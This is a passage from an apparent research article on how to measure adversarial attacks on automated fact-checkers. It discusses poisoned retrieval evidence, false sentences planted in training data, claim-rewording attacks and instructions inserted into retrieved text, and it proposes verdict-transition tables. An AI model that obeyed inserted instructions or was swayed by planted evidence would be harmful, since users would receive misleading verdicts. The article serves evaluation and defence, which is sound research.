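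Inserted instructions also make the NEI share harder to interpret. An attacker could instruct the model to answer "uncertain" and leave all the genuine evidence in place. Attack recall and the NEI share would then both be high, as they are when a planting attack fails because the planted text conflicts with the genuine evidence. Researchers would have to read the retrieved text to discover that the model had followed an inserted instruction.

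### False evidence in the training data

In *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking*, Qazi, McCrae and Nasir report an "adversarial retrieval rate" (ARR), another name for the poisoned share. If T is a set of claims, k the number of sentences retrieved for each, and a(c) the number of planted sentences among those retrieved for claim c, then

ARR = Σ a(c) / (k × |T|)

The sum runs over all claims in T, and |T| is the number of claims. The researchers used two datasets with evidence from web reports, RAWFC (three verdicts) and LIAR-RAW (six verdicts). A language model generated five false sentences per training claim. These sentences made up 3.1% of the evidence for RAWFC and 7.4% for LIAR-RAW. The table shows results for two retrievers, Nomic and Qwen. The last column gives the average number of planted sentences per claim, which is ARR multiplied by k.

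| Dataset and retriever | k | Relative loss of F1 | ARR | Planted sentences per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAWFC, Nomic | 3 | 8.9% | 15.7% | 0.5 |
| RAWFC, Nomic | 5 | 1.1% | 9.9% | 0.5 |
| RAWFC, Nomic | 10 | 8.0% | 6.8% | 0.7 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 3 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 0.2 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 5 | 4.6% | 11.6% | 0.6 |
| RAWFC, Qwen | 10 | 12.3% | 17.4% | 1.7 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 3 | 11.9% | 16.7% | 0.5 |
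| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 5 | 30.0% | 23.6% | 1.2 |
| LIAR-RAW, Nomic | 10 | 39.0% | 33.0% | 3.3 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 3 | 24.0% | 17.4% | 0.5 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 5 | 40.3% | 25.1% | 1.3 |
| LIAR-RAW, Qwen | 10 | 46.9% | 35.2% | 3.5 |

Similar retrieval rates (ARR) can come with different losses. On LIAR-RAW with three sentences, the loss was 11.9% at an ARR of 16.7% and 24.0% at an ARR of 17.4%. On RAWFC with the Qwen retriever, the loss was largest where the ARR was lowest. But each result comes from a single training run, and the researchers present the results as indicative only.

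ARR doesn't describe the evidence the verifier received during the test. The researchers planted sentences only in the evidence for training claims and calculated ARR over those claims. The evidence for the test claims was clean, and the verifier performed worse on them because it had learned from false evidence in training, whereas the attacks of Abdelnabi and Fritz left the verifier's training alone. A high ARR here therefore isn't evidence that an attacker got false text past the retriever for the claims being judged.

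The largest loss, 46.9%, is relative to a starting F1 score that was already low. F1 fell from 0.2797 to 0.1484, about 13 points on a 100-point scale. The effect on LIAR-RAW is real, since the average over five training runs fell from 0.271 to 0.140 with one retriever and from 0.266 to 0.133 with the other, far more than the variation between runs. The effect is less certain on RAWFC, where the averages fell from 0.556 to 0.519 and from 0.574 to 0.533, while the standard deviations between runs ranged from 0.019 to 0.049.

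Small losses also distort the study's measure of defences, which divides the F1 regained by the F1 lost. On RAWFC with the Nomic retriever, a filter called GLAD apparently recovered 138.8% of the loss, because F1 with the filter (0.570) was slightly higher than without any attack. With the Qwen retriever, a filter based only on vocabulary scored −116.3%, although it lowered F1 by just 0.048. The figures for GLAD on LIAR-RAW, 73% and 80%, are more reliable because the attack lowered F1 much more there.

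### Tests that change the claim

Attack recall doesn't apply to tests that reword claims, because they have no altered evidence, but researchers could still report which verdicts replaced which. In *FACTEVAL*, Mamta and Cocarascu (2025) made 16 kinds of small changes to FEVER claims and left the evidence unchanged. For example, they changed "LinkedIn is based in Russia" to "Liknedin is based in russia". They tested BERT and three large language models.

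Their measures are accuracy, F1 and an attack success rate, which is the percentage of altered claims that mislead the model. Any incorrect verdict counts as a successful attack. A supported claim judged "not enough information" therefore counts the same as one judged "refuted", although FEVER's three labels would make it easy to separate the two.

In *DECEIVE-AFC*, Ou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to reword claims repeatedly until a fact-checker with web search gave a wrong verdict. The changes included double negatives, irrelevant background and indirect references to people. They tested 1,642 claims from the MOCHEG dataset, excluding those labelled NEI, and defined only two verdicts, true and false. The attack lowered DEFAME's accuracy from 78.7% to 53.7%, but the results don't show whether any of the correct verdicts it lost became abstentions.

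The attack success rate on DEFAME was 31.4%, but accuracy fell by only 25 points. If both figures are shares of all the claims, at least 6% of the verdicts must have changed from wrong to right. A transition table would show these changes directly.

Ou and colleagues count a wrong verdict as a success only if the reworded claim keeps the original meaning. This condition changes which version of their attack scores higher. On the model they used to develop the attack, the full version flipped 42.1% of verdicts, and 36.6% of the attacks were valid successes. Without the component that checks meaning during rewording, 43.3% of verdicts flipped, but only 23.1% of the attacks were valid successes.

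A fact-checker may also refuse to answer, which fits neither "true" nor "false". A system called HiSS often did this when an existing attack replaced letters in claims with numbers and symbols. Ou and colleagues left these results out because people would also struggle to read such claims. Leaving them out may be reasonable for judging the attack, but a refusal leaves the user without a verdict.

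### Transition tables with more than three verdicts

Neither *GPE* nor *Adversarial Robustness of Retrieval-Based Fact-Checking* reports which verdicts replaced which. *The One-Pixel of Reasoning* (2026), which studies how true but misleading statements affect language-model agents, comes closer. It analyzes changes in decisions, including errors repaired and correct decisions preserved. This separates gains from losses, but a full table of verdict changes also has to record the new verdict.

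The NEI share extends easily to any number of verdicts. If n(i→j) is the number of claims whose verdict changed from i to j, then

share of changes to verdict j = Σᵢ n(i→j) / all changed verdicts

where i runs over every verdict except j. The shares for all verdicts add up to 100%.

In this invented example, which uses AVeriTeC's four verdicts, an attacker plants false texts that support a set of claims, most of which the system had refuted. The attacker leaves the genuine evidence in place. Rows show the verdict before the attack, and columns show the verdict after it.

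| Before | Supported | Refuted | Not enough evidence | Conflicting evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 138 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 150 |
| Refuted | 60 | 155 | 15 | 70 | 300 |
| Not enough evidence | 12 | 1 | 15 | 2 | 30 |
| Conflicting evidence | 5 | 1 | 1 | 13 | 20 |
| Total | 215 | 159 | 35 | 91 | 500 |

The attack changed 179 verdicts. Of these, 77 (43%) became "supported", 78 (44%) "conflicting evidence", 20 (11%) "not enough evidence" and 4 (2%) "refuted". Planted evidence seems to have succeeded on some claims and created a conflict on others, and there is little sign that the attack hid evidence.

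Merging "not enough evidence" and "conflicting evidence" into NEI would hide this pattern. The three changes between those two verdicts would no longer count as changes, leaving 176 changes, of which 95 (54%) went from "supported" or "refuted" to NEI. Since 19 of the 176 started as NEI, chance alone would give an NEI share of about 45%. The merged share is not far above that, so it would not clearly indicate either planting or camouflaging. Researchers who need to compare their results with FEVER can also report the merged share, but they should calculate it from the full table.

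The chance level also depends on the number of verdicts. With V verdicts, a changed verdict can go to V − 1 others. If all of them are equally likely, and qⱼ is the fraction of changed verdicts that started as j, the expected share of changes to j is

(1 − qⱼ) / (V − 1)

In the example, q for "not enough evidence" is 15/179, or 8.4%, so the expected share is about 31%, well above the observed 11%. With six verdicts and q close to zero, the expected share would be 20%, so an NEI share of 30% would be high for a system with six verdicts but low for one with three. As with three verdicts, deleting the evidence gives a more realistic reference level than assuming that every change is equally likely.

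When verdicts are ordered, as in GPE, the size of a change matters too. A change from "false" to "mostly false" is minor, whereas one from "false" to "mostly true" reverses the verdict. Researchers can sort the changes into reversals, smaller shifts along the scale, and changes to or from "uncertain", which is not on the scale. Refusals and unreadable outputs need a separate category. Counting them as NEI would exaggerate how often the system found the evidence insufficient, and leaving them out would make the attack look less harmful.

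Larger tables need more claims. Three verdicts allow six kinds of change, four allow twelve and six allow thirty, so many of the cells will contain only a few claims. Fact2Fiction's 150 failures on DEFAME at the 1% budget would be spread over six cells, because every claim started as SUP or REF. That would be enough to estimate the common transitions but not the rare ones. Publishing counts instead of percentages would show this uncertainty and let readers combine cells to suit their comparison.
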